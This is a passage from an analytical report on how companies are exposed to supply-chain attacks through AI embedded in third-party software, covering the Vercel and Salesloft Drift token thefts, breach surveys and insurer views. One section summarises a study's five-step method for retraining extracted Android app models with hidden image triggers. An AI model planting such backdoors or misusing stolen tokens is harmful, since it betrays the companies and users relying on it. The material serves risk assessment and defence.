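In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service with a model that detects nudity in pictures so that other apps can blur them. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine studied it in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) using a Pixel 6, which had gone on sale three years before the service was introduced. A bank that had already issued these phones to its staff could have acquired an image classifier without making a new purchase.

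When a vendor calls a model run by another company, it may not need to install anything on the customer's machines. It can start sending data to that company and announce the change in a notice. European data-protection law requires vendors to tell their customers about subprocessors, the other firms that handle customers' personal data on the vendor's behalf. Salesloft, an American company that makes software for sales teams, used notices in its *Trust Center* to add Ada Chatbot to its existing services in March 2026 and 1Mind in May. A customer that had signed its contract years earlier then had two more fourth parties, and would have known only if somebody read the notices.

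An employee acting alone can also bring a model into a company by signing up for an AI product with a work account. This happened at Vercel and had serious consequences.

### Backdoors in models from real Android apps

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tested whether an attacker could put backdoors in models that app makers had already released. They collected 38,387 apps in image-related categories, such as photography and shopping, and found 89 models in 66 of them, or about one app in 580. They searched only the usual folders for models in two related formats, so they probably missed many.

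They attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and possible answers they could establish. These included models that identify traffic signs, banknotes, pneumonia and diseases of the retina. The attack had five steps:

1. The researchers took the model file out of the app.
2. They rebuilt the model in a form that allows training, because apps ship models that can only compute answers.
3. They didn't have the original training data, so they collected new pictures that matched the model's categories.
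4. They hid a short piece of text in some of the pictures, by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and gave those pictures the label they wanted the model to produce.
5. They retrained the model on the normal and altered pictures together, then converted it back to the app's format.

On average, the backdoor worked on 96.38% of triggered pictures, while accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed, from 91.22% to 91.15%. Individual models varied more. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell from 90.06% to 85.26%, which a careful hospital might notice.

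The hidden text did little to make the attack more successful, since a plain white square in the corner of the picture worked 95.34% of the time. But a person looking at the picture won't see the text. An earlier attack, DeepPayload, adds a separate trigger detector that a customer could notice in the model. On the same 11 models, DeepPayload worked 83.88% of the time and cut average accuracy to 87.90%.

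An attacker can do all this with only a copy of the app, which anyone can download, and a model file without effective protection. But the backdoored model is then on the attacker's own machine. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker can swap it for the model on a victim's device, but they don't show how. Whether a company that uses the app faces a serious risk depends on whether an attacker can make that swap.

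### Attacks on the device and attacks upstream

An attacker could get the altered model onto a bank employee's phone in several ways. They could break into the phone and replace the file there, which isn't a supply-chain attack because it targets the bank's own equipment directly. They could break into the app maker and change the model before the next update, which would be a supply-chain attack even by ENISA's strict test. They could also put a counterfeit copy of the app in an app store. This counts as a supply-chain attack under the broad definition, for the same reason that a poisoned upload to a model hub does.

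Most research on shipped models deals with attackers at the device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on mobile devices, describes three types of attacker. One controls the model's input, another can read or change the model file, and the third can watch or interfere with the phone while the model runs. The survey describes attacks on the model file as more practical than attacks through the input, because attackers can work on their own installation of the app, whereas the phone's user normally chooses the input.

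Huang and colleagues also warn that access to a model doesn't by itself let an attacker exploit the system around it. Some attacks require repackaging, which means taking an app apart, adding malicious code and putting it back together. The survey calls this impracticable and detectable once the app is on users' devices.

The SafetyCore study also concerns an attacker downstream of the supplier. Guyomard and colleagues extracted Google's model from the phone and used it to calculate small changes to pictures that would make the model misjudge them. Somebody could use such a picture to get past the filter on another person's phone. This wouldn't be a supply-chain attack, because nobody would have tampered with what Google delivered.

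*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the security of models that run on devices. About a quarter of the papers on attacks concern theft of the model or other intellectual property, and half of the proposed defences address such theft. These defences protect the app maker from its users, but a company that buys the software needs protection from whatever the maker delivers. Encrypting the model makes it harder for the company to inspect what it receives.

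App makers also get models from others. Most of the 89 models that Wei and colleagues found were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2, two small public image models. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore spread to many apps, although fine-tuning might weaken it. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests how much such apps have in common. The attackers identified the public model from which each app's model was derived, used it to design misleading inputs, and fooled 38 of 53 Android apps.

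### From a game cheat to Vercel's customers

In the best-documented attacks through AI products, the software called a model over a network, and the attackers wanted the access that customers had given the software. Many products get this access through OAuth, which lets one online service act in a user's account at another without knowing the password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the service receives a token, a secret code that it presents each time it uses the account. Anyone who steals the token can usually use the account with the same permissions.

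Context.ai makes software agents for office work. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a product in which agents build documents, presentations and spreadsheets and can act in the user's other applications. Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. The attack in spring 2026 went from one to the other and then to Vercel's customers:

1. In February, malware called Lumma Stealer infected the computer of a Context.ai employee. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, the employee had been downloading cheats for the online game Roblox. The malware took work passwords, including those for the employee's Google account.
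2. In March, an intruder got into the servers that Context.ai rented from Amazon. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion, but the intruder had probably already copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
3. One of these users worked at Vercel. The employee had signed up with a Vercel work account and chosen "Allow All" when the suite asked for permissions.
4. The attacker used that token to take over the employee's Google work account, and through it the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
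5. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read some of its customers' environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys.

Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The attacker got variables that customers hadn't marked. Vercel (2026) advised customers to treat any API keys, database passwords and signing keys among these variables as exposed. If the bank had hosted a website on Vercel, the attacker could have obtained the key to its summariser through a break-in at an AI company the bank had never heard of.

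The first step is the least certain. Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that this infection started the attack, because it has records of only one such infection at Context.ai. It also says that prompt action on the stolen passwords would have prevented everything that followed, but it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells information about stolen passwords. The later steps are better established because both companies describe them.

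CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* notes that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Vercel says the incident originated at Context.ai. Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both have a point, since the attack depended on both the theft of the token and the access it gave. Context.ai had investigated the March intrusion with the security firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it believed was affected before learning from Vercel that the intruder had used one of its tokens.

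Vercel said that a limited subset of its customers lost data, but hasn't said how many. It estimated that the theft from Context.ai could affect hundreds of users at many organisations. A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, offered what it said was Vercel's data, although a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their websites. It closed the incident on 16 October.

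### The Salesloft Drift theft

Eight months before Vercel's disclosure, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens on a much larger scale. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find potential customers. The Record describes its maker as an AI chatbot company that Salesloft had acquired the year before. Customers usually connect Drift to Salesforce, a service for keeping sales and customer support records.

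Salesloft published the main findings of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. From March to June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. They then got into Drift's servers at Amazon and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google at first thought the theft affected only Salesforce. On 28 August it confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google work accounts,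 and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Estimates of the number of victims differ. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst says Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce refers to a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. The true number is probably between 22 and 700, because some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost nothing and some victims may not have disclosed the breach.

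One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a detailed account of the attack (Cloudflare, 2025). It had used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer-support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Customers sometimes paste passwords into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

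| | Context.ai and Vercel | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| What the product did | Agents produced documents and acted in the user's other applications | A chatbot answered website visitors |
| How the attackers got in | Probably through passwords stolen from an employee's computer | Through Salesloft's GitHub account; Salesloft hasn't explained how they got into that |
| Who connected the product | One employee, apparently without the company's approval | The customer company |
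| What the tokens opened | The employee's Google work account, and from there Vercel's systems | Salesforce records and, in a few cases, email |
| Known or possible reach | A limited subset of Vercel's customers; possibly hundreds of other Context.ai users | Possibly more than 700 organisations |

### Whether these were attacks through embedded models

AI was a selling point of both products, but no published account reports that the attackers altered a model or tried to. They wanted tokens, which would have worked equally well whether or not the models were running.

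That is the main reason to call these incidents ordinary software risk. If Drift had been a simple contact form with the same access to Salesforce, the attackers could have stolen the same records in the same way. Analysts mostly explain the Vercel case without reference to models. Trend Micro attributes it to the trust that OAuth creates between online services, which lets an attacker bypass a company's outer defences. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* concludes that companies have adopted online software faster than they have learned to secure it.

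The incidents arguably count as exposure through embedded models, because the access was granted for AI agents to use. An agent that works across someone's applications needs permission to open them, so a company that adopts such agents will tend to hand out broad tokens. Lowenstein Sandler (2025), a law firm, wrote after the Drift theft that it expected more breaches at vendors that use AI, because AI integrations had become so common. Someone who tampered with the model could also use this access. If an attacker had altered the model behind Context.ai's agents, the agents could have searched the Vercel employee's mailbox.

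This argument is stronger for Context.ai than for Drift. It is hard to see why a conventional program for making presentations would need "Allow All", but sales software without any AI has long needed access to customer records. The argument shows only that AI products can increase a company's exposure by collecting permissions, and it provides no evidence that anyone attacks embedded models.

Both incidents count here as supply-chain attacks through third-party software, even though neither was an attack on a model, because this report defines that route to include the vendor's code, servers and accounts as well as its model. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel case "in effect a double supply chain attack", because the attack passed through Context.ai to Vercel and then through Vercel to Vercel's customers.

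How a company classifies these incidents affects what it does next. If the bank filed them under AI risk, it might test its vendors' models, which would have stopped neither attack. Replacing an AI product with a conventional one wouldn't help either if the replacement held the same tokens. Preventing employees from approving broad permissions by themselves would probably have stopped the attack at Vercel. But if the bank treated the incidents as ordinary software risk and left that risk to the people who review purchases, it could miss products like AI Office Suite, which Vercel never purchased.

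Whether the Drift theft counts as an AI supply-chain attack also affects the statistics. It may have affected hundreds of organisations, whereas backdoored weights have no publicly confirmed victim. A count of "AI supply-chain attacks" that included Drift would therefore consist almost entirely of credential theft, and readers could easily mistake it for evidence that criminals are tampering with models.

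### Why this route is the hardest to see

A company may use a model embedded in third-party software without anyone there knowing, whereas at least one of its programmers knows about any model it trains, downloads or calls.

Vendors disclose their models unevenly. UpGuard (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring suppliers, looked for public lists of subprocessors at the 250 vendors its customers monitored most often. It found lists for 147, while the other 103 disclose their subprocessors only on request. Of the 147, 36% listed OpenAI, 10% listed Google's AI services and 9% listed Anthropic. These figures seem to date from around the end of 2024, so they are probably too low for today. They were likely too low even then, because UpGuard's software could read only 119 of the 147 lists, and vendors don't have to list a provider that handles no personal data.

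Inspecting the software doesn't always reveal which models it contains or what they do. Wei and colleagues couldn't determine the purpose of 11 of the 89 models they extracted. Some apps encrypt the model, and others download it directly into memory each time, so a search of the device's storage wouldn't find it. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the customer has no copy to inspect.

The chain may extend beyond a vendor's provider. Context.ai's agents acted in a user's other applications through another company's service, which Context.ai didn't name in its statement. UpGuard found that vendors using Microsoft's AI services were often using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Of the 250 vendors, 14% had websites that ran code from an outside AI company, most often a chatbot. Someone who types a support question into one of these chatbots may be sending it to a firm that neither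 the bank nor its staff knew was involved.

Another company may also buy a supplier after a customer has chosen it. Customers who chose the chatbot company Drift before 2024 had a new supplier, Salesloft, by the time of the theft, and Salesloft's security notices now carry the joint name Clari/Salesloft. These customers may have reviewed Drift's security carefully, but the intruders got in through the GitHub account of Salesloft, its new owner.

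A software contract may predate the model the software now uses. Suppose the bank signed for its hiring tool in 2021, when the software sorted applications by keyword, and the vendor later added a language model to rank them. The contract would probably not specify which model the vendor may use, or whether the vendor must warn the bank before changing models. The bank's security team would have assessed a keyword search. The vendor's invoice might not prompt the team to review the tool again, and the recruiters might think that the tool had improved.

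### What could go wrong with the hiring tool

The people who could harm the bank through its hiring tool include the vendor's staff, anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems, and anyone who supplies the vendor with models, code or servers. If the vendor calls a hosted model, they also include everyone who could alter that model. Some may work for companies that joined the supply chain after the bank signed its contract. The bank is less able to name the people it depends on with this route than with any of the other three.

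An altered model could move certain applicants up or down the ranking. What else an attacker could reach depends mainly on the permissions that the bank or its employees have granted. If recruiters upload CVs by hand, an intruder at the vendor gets those CVs, but if the tool collects applications by reading the recruiters' email, the intruder may also get the email and any passwords in it. The exposure also depends on where the tool runs. Context.ai says the theft did not affect its separate product for large companies, which runs on the customers' own premises.

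The bank has some chance of noticing a stolen token, because the thief has to use it on the bank's own accounts, which keep logs. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so a successful login from anywhere else was suspicious. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from its remaining logs, even though the attackers had deleted the export job. But it started looking only after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, 11 days after the first login and three days after the vendors had cut off the attackers.

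A change to the model itself would be much harder to notice. The recruiters would see candidates listed in a different order, but vendors often change their rankings for innocent reasons. Even if the bank reran old applications through the tool and got different results, it would know only that something had changed at the vendor or one of the vendor's suppliers.

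## Does the choice of route decide the exposure?

More outsiders could tamper with the bank's hiring tool than with its fraud detector. But malicious code in the software that trains the fraud detector could copy years of card transactions, while someone who broke into the hiring tool's vendor might get only CVs. So it isn't obvious which tool exposes the bank more, or how much of the difference comes from the route.

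### Three rival claims

1. Only models from outside expose a company to supply-chain attack.
2. Every route exposes a company, and the routes differ in the kind of exposure.
3. The route matters less than the access that the company gives the model.

A company that trains its own model is still exposed to supply-chain attack, because attackers can compromise the software and other inputs it gets from outside, as the attacks on training libraries showed. Using a model made by someone else adds one kind of exposure, inherited backdoors, but avoiding such models doesn't remove the other risks.

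A route exposes a company if it involves at least one outsider who could do harm. By that definition, every route exposes nearly every company, since hardly any make their own processors and software libraries. The claim also depends on the routes differing enough to affect what a company does. Even then, it doesn't rank the routes, so a bank that accepts it still doesn't know where to spend its security budget.

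The claim about access assumes that the harm from a compromise depends mainly on what the compromised system can access, and that a company can set that access independently of the route. The second assumption is mostly right. For example, the bank could let a hosted assistant issue refunds, or restrict a derived one to drafting replies for staff.

But "the access that the company gives the model" is too narrow. The torchtriton package stole keys from programmers' machines without using any model's permissions. The claim is more plausible if access includes whatever the model's libraries, vendors and tokens can reach. A hiring tool that can read only CVs can also do harm if recruiters trust its rankings, so influence over decisions would have to count too. Each extension makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, because it comes closer to saying that harm depends on how much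 harm something can do.

### The routes side by side

| Route | Who upstream could make a change | What the change could reach | Whether the company could notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Maintainers of training software; sellers of data and labels; operators of rented servers; for web text, the public | The weights, and everything the training account can access | Best chance, because it holds the data, code and weights, but accuracy tests miss backdoors |
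| Derivation | The original developer and its data suppliers; everyone who altered the model later; the hub; maintainers of the loading software | The machine that loads the files, and whatever relies on the model's output | Good chance for code and templates, poor for backdoors in the weights |
| API call | The provider, its staff and suppliers; any intermediary | Requests and answers, and more if software acts on the answers; a bad client library can also reach the company's machines | Poor for the model, because the company has no weights or server logs; better for a library |
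| Third-party software | The vendor and its staff; the vendor's own suppliers, including any model provider | Data in the product, decisions based on its output, and any accounts the company has connected | Some chance for misuse of accounts, which leaves logs; poor for changes to the model |

The route largely determines who could make a change and what the company can inspect. The company's own decisions have more influence on what the change could reach. To compare the two effects, write the expected yearly loss from one model as

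L = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where pᵢ is the chance that supplier i suffers a compromise that the company fails to stop in time, and hᵢ is the cost if it does. Choosing another route mainly changes the suppliers and their p's, while restricting access mainly lowers the h's.

Suppose the bank's assistant had a 1% yearly chance of a harmful compromise as a hosted model and 3% as a derived one, or the reverse. Suppose also that a compromise would cost £50,000 if the assistant could only draft replies and £5 million if it could issue refunds. The choice of route would then alter the expected loss by a factor of three, and the choice of access would alter it by a factor of 100.

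These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the route matter more. If one route were a thousand times as likely to suffer a compromise as another, restricting refunds would matter less than switching routes. The third claim therefore assumes that harm varies more with access than the chance of compromise varies with the route. That seems reasonable for agents that can move money or run commands, but there is less access to remove from a summariser whose work a lawyer always checks.

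### IBM's breach surveys

IBM sponsors and analyses a yearly study of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and draws on 3,470 interviews. Of these organisations, 13%, or about 78, reported a security incident involving their AI models or applications that led to a breach. The report breaks those incidents down by where the AI came from. The numbers of organisations below are calculated from the report's percentages.

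| Source of the AI | Share of incidents | Approximate number | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, delivered as a service | 29% | 23 | API call or third-party software |
| Trained in-house | 26% | 20 | In-house training |
| Open source | 26% | 20 | Derivation |
| Vendor, run on the company's premises | 19% | 15 | Third-party software |

IBM concluded that "where an AI model or application comes from matters", and called the 29% a majority, although it is only the largest of four shares. The difference between the two kinds of vendor AI is about eight organisations. According to the report's limitations section, margins of error can't be applied to the data because the sampling wasn't scientific, and the sample may lean towards organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes.

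The next edition supports a different conclusion. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. AI-related breaches rose to 21% of the total, or about 126, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports "similar security incident rates" for open-source and third-party vendor deployments. It describes the AI incidents as "less about model selection and more about model and environmental security".

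IBM infers that the core problem is how organisations manage and secure their AI, not simply whether they build or buy it. This goes further than the comparison supports, because open-source models and vendors' products both come from outside, and similar rates for the two are not evidence about models that companies trained themselves. The article also gives no figures for either rate. In the news report *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, Joos (2026) says that running an open-source or a "proprietary" model made almost no difference. Readers could easily take "proprietary" to include in-house models, which IBM's sentence does not mention.

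Neither edition shows how the routes compare for supply-chain attacks. In 2025, 30% of the organisations with AI incidents reported a supply-chain compromise, which IBM defined as including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins. Organisations also reported attacks that extracted training data from a model's answers (24%), inputs designed to fool the model (21%), prompt injection (17%) and data poisoning (15%), and each could name more than one type. Even if every poisoning case counted as a supply-chain attack, fewer than half of the organisations would have had one. The 26% for in-house models doesn't refute the claim that only outside models expose a company, because those incidents may have been direct attacks on finished models. The attacks on training libraries are much better evidence against that claim.

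SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins as a root cause in 27% of AI incidents, and cloud misconfigurations in another 27%. A compromised API belongs to the supply chain only if a supplier runs it. If an attacker guessed the password to a bank's own API, no supplier would be involved.

The surveys also cover only one kind of harm, the exposure of records. The 2025 study includes breaches that put between 2,960 and 113,620 records at risk. Tampering with the bank's fraud detector so that it approved stolen cards might not leak any records, in which case the bank would not qualify for the study. These figures are therefore much more likely to include stolen credentials and customer files than changes to a model's behaviour.

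### Access controls in the surveys

In the 2025 edition, 97% of the organisations with AI incidents lacked proper AI access controls, and in the 2026 edition 92% did. These figures alone are weak evidence that access matters, because nearly every company might lack such controls. For comparison, Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the 2026 edition's finding that just 40% of organisations used any access controls on AI models and data.

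If that 40% refers to all 602 organisations, about 241 had controls and 361 did not. Of the 126 or so with AI incidents, about 10 had controls and 116 did not. About 32% of organisations without controls (116 of 361) would then have had an AI incident, roughly eight times the 4% among those with controls (10 of 241). This comparison is more useful than any the surveys offer on routes.

The true difference is probably smaller. "Proper" controls may be a stricter standard than any controls, in which case some organisations in the 40% also belong in the 92%. People who have just investigated a breach are also more likely to judge that their controls were inadequate. However, organisations that hardly use AI have little reason to control access to it and little chance of an AI incident, so they make the group without controls look safer than it is.

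IBM's question seems to be mainly about who can get at a company's AI models and data, whereas the third claim is about what the model and its software can reach. A figure closer to that claim, from Baker Donelson's summary, is that 46% of organisations secure the accounts, keys and other credentials that programs use in AI workflows. The summary doesn't say whether those organisations had fewer incidents. IBM sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that controls matter more than the choice of model.

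### Why shares of incidents can't rank the routes

Suppose 800 companies used vendor AI as a service and 200 ran it on their own premises, and that 29 of the first group and 19 of the second had one incident each. The service would account for more incidents, but running the AI on premises would be riskier, because 9.5% of the companies doing so would have had an incident, compared with 3.6% of those using the service.

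In general, if s is a route's share of incidents and u is its share of users, then for routes A and B

rate on A / rate on B = (s_A / s_B) / (u_A / u_B)

With IBM's 2025 shares, s_A / s_B is 29/19, or about 1.5. So vendor AI as a service had the higher incident rate only if the number of organisations in the sample using it was less than about 1.5 times the number running vendor AI on their premises. The report doesn't give either number.

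Other surveys, like DSIT's in Britain, suggest that far more companies buy AI than develop it. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 53% of EU enterprises using AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* reports that in 2024 around 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI and under 2% had developed AI in-house.

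In IBM's 2025 figures, vendor AI of both kinds accounted for 48% of incidents and in-house models for 26%, a ratio of only about 1.8 to one. Combined with the ratio for European manufacturers, this would make an incident at least 1.6 times as likely for a company that trained its own model as for one that bought AI. That estimate is unreliable, because European manufacturers are not representative of breached organisations worldwide, and a company that trains models is probably larger, runs more of them and has more staff to notice an attack. But the calculation shows that IBM's shares are compatible with either route being more exposed.

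A fair comparison would have to follow the same companies over the same period, including those with no breach, and count the models they used by each route. Even this might fail for embedded models, because companies don't know about all of them. In the 2025 survey, 11% of organisations were unsure whether they had suffered an incident involving shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. The share of organisations reporting such incidents rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, according to Baker Donelson, though some of that rise may come from companies looking harder for them.

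### How suppliers add up

Each route brings several suppliers, and small chances add up. If a company has n independent suppliers and each has the same yearly chance p of a compromise, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 40 suppliers and p = 0.5%, the yearly chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Each supplier would be compromised once every 200 years on average, but the company would see a compromise among its suppliers about every five years. With 10 suppliers the yearly chance would be about 5%, and with 100 it would be about 39%.

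The 0.5% is an assumption, and real suppliers differ, but these differences can have little effect on the total risk. If one supplier had a 10% chance of compromise and the other 39 shared the remaining risk equally, so that the average stayed at 0.5%, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 19%. The remedy would change, however, because dropping the weak supplier would cut the risk roughly in half, whereas dropping one of 40 equal suppliers would barely affect it.

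The assumption that suppliers are compromised independently is more doubtful, because they share cloud companies, libraries and build tools. The LiteLLM attack, for example, began with a security scanner. Shared dependence generally makes years with a compromise rarer but more damaging. In the extreme case, all 40 of the bank's suppliers would be compromised only when one company they all depend on was. The chance of at least one compromise in a year would then be 0.5% rather than 18%, but it would affect all 40 suppliers at once.

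The formula also measures compromises of suppliers rather than harm to the company. If only one compromise in ten harmed the bank, each supplier would contribute 0.05%, and the total would fall from 18% to about 2%. Limiting what each supplier can reach can reduce the share of compromises that cause harm, which gives some support to the claim about access.

No one knows the right n either, because it should include the suppliers' own suppliers. Counting only the firms that invoice the bank would make an API call look safer than in-house training, but only because the count would leave out the provider's suppliers.

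### When many companies fail together

A bank with a 2% yearly chance of a harmful compromise faces the same risk whether or not other banks share the danger, but for a group of companies it matters a great deal whether they fail separately. Suppose 100 companies each face that 2% chance. They could have separate suppliers that fail independently, or they could all depend on one provider whose compromise would harm every one of them.

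| In a given year | Separate suppliers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies harmed | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one company suffers harm | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Chance that ten or more suffer harm | 0.00003 | 0.02 |

The 0.00003 comes from the binomial distribution. With independent failures, the chance of exactly k victims is

C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies from 100. Adding this up from k = 10 to 100 gives about 0.00003, or one year in 29,000. With the shared provider, ten or more companies suffer whenever any do, so the chance is one year in 50.

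Real companies are somewhere in between. If each faced a 1% risk from its own suppliers and a 1% risk from a shared provider, the average would still be about two victims a year, and the chance of ten or more would be about 1%. So even a partly shared risk makes a mass failure hundreds of times as likely as with separate suppliers.

Companies can also share a provider without calling it over an API. A backdoor in a popular open-weight model could spread to thousands of derived models, and malicious code in a training library could reach companies that use only their own weights. However, a hosted model can change for every customer at once, while companies that hold their own copies update on different days, and those that keep an older version may avoid the attack.

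The same trade-off exists inside a single company. Suppose the bank used four models from four independent suppliers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a harmful compromise. In any year, the bank would have about a 7.8% chance that at least one supplier was compromised and about a one-in-six-million chance that all four were. With a single supplier for all four models, both chances would be 2%. The bank may prefer fewer suppliers if it mainly fears losing customers' data, but it should prefer more if it mainly fears having no working model.

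### What Guy Carpenter and CyberCube tell insurers

Insurers care about simultaneous failures because the premiums from 100 customers can cover two claims a year, but perhaps not 100 at once. Guy Carpenter arranges reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. CyberCube sells insurers software for modelling cyber risk.

In August 2024 Guy Carpenter warned that an AI vendor becomes a single point of failure for every customer that uses its models. It also argued that AI development favours concentration, because a vendor with more customers and data tends to have a better product, which attracts more customers.

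Three months later, Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, written with CyberCube, divided the risk into frequency (how often an event happens), footprint (which companies it affects) and severity (what each loses). In the example of the 100 companies, the shared provider makes harmful events rarer but increases their footprint. The paper examined how attackers might use AI and left failures of AI systems for later research. It gave several reasons why those failures would be hard to measure, including that AI adoption was new and that much depends on the role AI plays in each business.

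By 2025, Guy Carpenter's specialists were telling actuaries that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models are built to capture. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports their session and cites CyberCube's definition of the term as an incident on a shared technology that may disrupt many companies. Richard McCauley of Guy Carpenter said that CyberCube and Cyence, a rival modelling firm, both agreed, because they thought AI was not widespread enough, and its effect on companies' revenue not large enough, to qualify. They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and severe first.

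This seems to contradict the August 2024 paper, which two speakers at the session, Jess Fung and Matthew Berninger, co-wrote. The difference is mostly one of scale, since a vendor can be a single point of failure for its own customers without being able to cause an insurance catastrophe. At the session, Berninger compared using a hosted model to going to a store, and downloading one to having the store deliver to your house. He saw risk in both, because the store may be closed and the delivery may contain a bug or a backdoor. That is close to the claim that every route exposes a company in its own way.

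CyberCube's emphasis had changed by 2026. Insurance Times (2026), covering a CyberCube report in April, quoted a director on how dependence on a few dominant providers creates shared points of exposure across insured companies. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a later CyberCube framework, treat AI itself as a single point of failure. They say that thousands of organisations depend on a handful of foundation models and the software layers around them, so one flaw, bad update or compromise could spread to many companies at once. The change may reflect companies' growing reliance on AI since the 2025 session, when the objection was that AI's footprint was too small.

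The two positions still differ less than they seem to. Laux and colleagues describe the outage of a model provider as a new version of a familiar cyber risk, and concede that this category largely fits existing cyber insurance. The only incident they list under supply-chain and dependency failure is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release in June 2026, which they attribute to the US government. Customers lost access to the model, but nobody had tampered with it. A supply-chain attack through a model that harms thousands of companies at once is still hypothetical.

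An outage at AWS gives some idea of what a large shared failure costs insurers. CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, and expected them to add claims worth only a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of cyber insurers' premiums. The upper estimate is about 15 times the lower, so the losses were very uncertain even after the event. An attack could cost more than an equally widespread outage, because restoring the service doesn't undo the theft of data.

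Both firms earn money from insurers' worries about simultaneous losses, which is a reason for caution about their warnings. CyberCube alone serves over 100 insurance institutions. However, the firms' incentives don't all favour alarm. When CyberCube advised that AI did not yet count as a single point of failure, it was also defending the scope of its own product, because its catastrophe model did not include such events as of late 2024.

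Insurers also lack the data to settle the question. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for or which other systems it has connected. Two companies with the same provider could therefore look identical to an insurer, even if one only uses the model to summarise meetings and the other lets it make payments.

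## What a company can check on each route

Suppose the bank wants to let its support assistant issue refunds. Before it does, it can check four things:

- Identity: is this the file or service that its name refers to?
- Origin: who made it, and from what?
- Behaviour: what does it do when it runs?
- Containment: what could it reach if it turned out to be malicious?

A model that passes one check can still fail another. A file can be exactly what a well-known developer released and still contain a backdoor. A model of unknown origin may do little harm if the program using it can't access anything valuable.

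| Route | Identity | Origin | Behaviour | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Yes, for weights and libraries | Good for the company's own records, poor for web text and outside labels | Full testing, though backdoors can pass | Yes |
| Derivation | Yes, if the publisher provides a hash or signature | Mostly the publisher's word | Full testing, though backdoors can pass | Yes |
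| API call | Yes for the provider's servers, but only statistical evidence for the model | The provider's word | Tests of answers, which a later change can make out of date | Yes, by limiting what the company sends and what it does with the answers |
| Third-party software | Yes for the installed program, usually no for a model that runs elsewhere | The vendor's word, often about other firms' work | Tests of the whole product | Partly, through the permissions that the company grants |

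File scanners, backdoor detectors and tests for swapped models look for signs of bad behaviour or substitution, and a careful attacker can get past each of them. Signatures, supplier records and containment do not rely on finding such signs.

### Hashes and signatures

A company can check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short strings computed from the files' contents. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. If the bank records the hash of the model it tested in January, it can confirm in June that its servers still load the same file.

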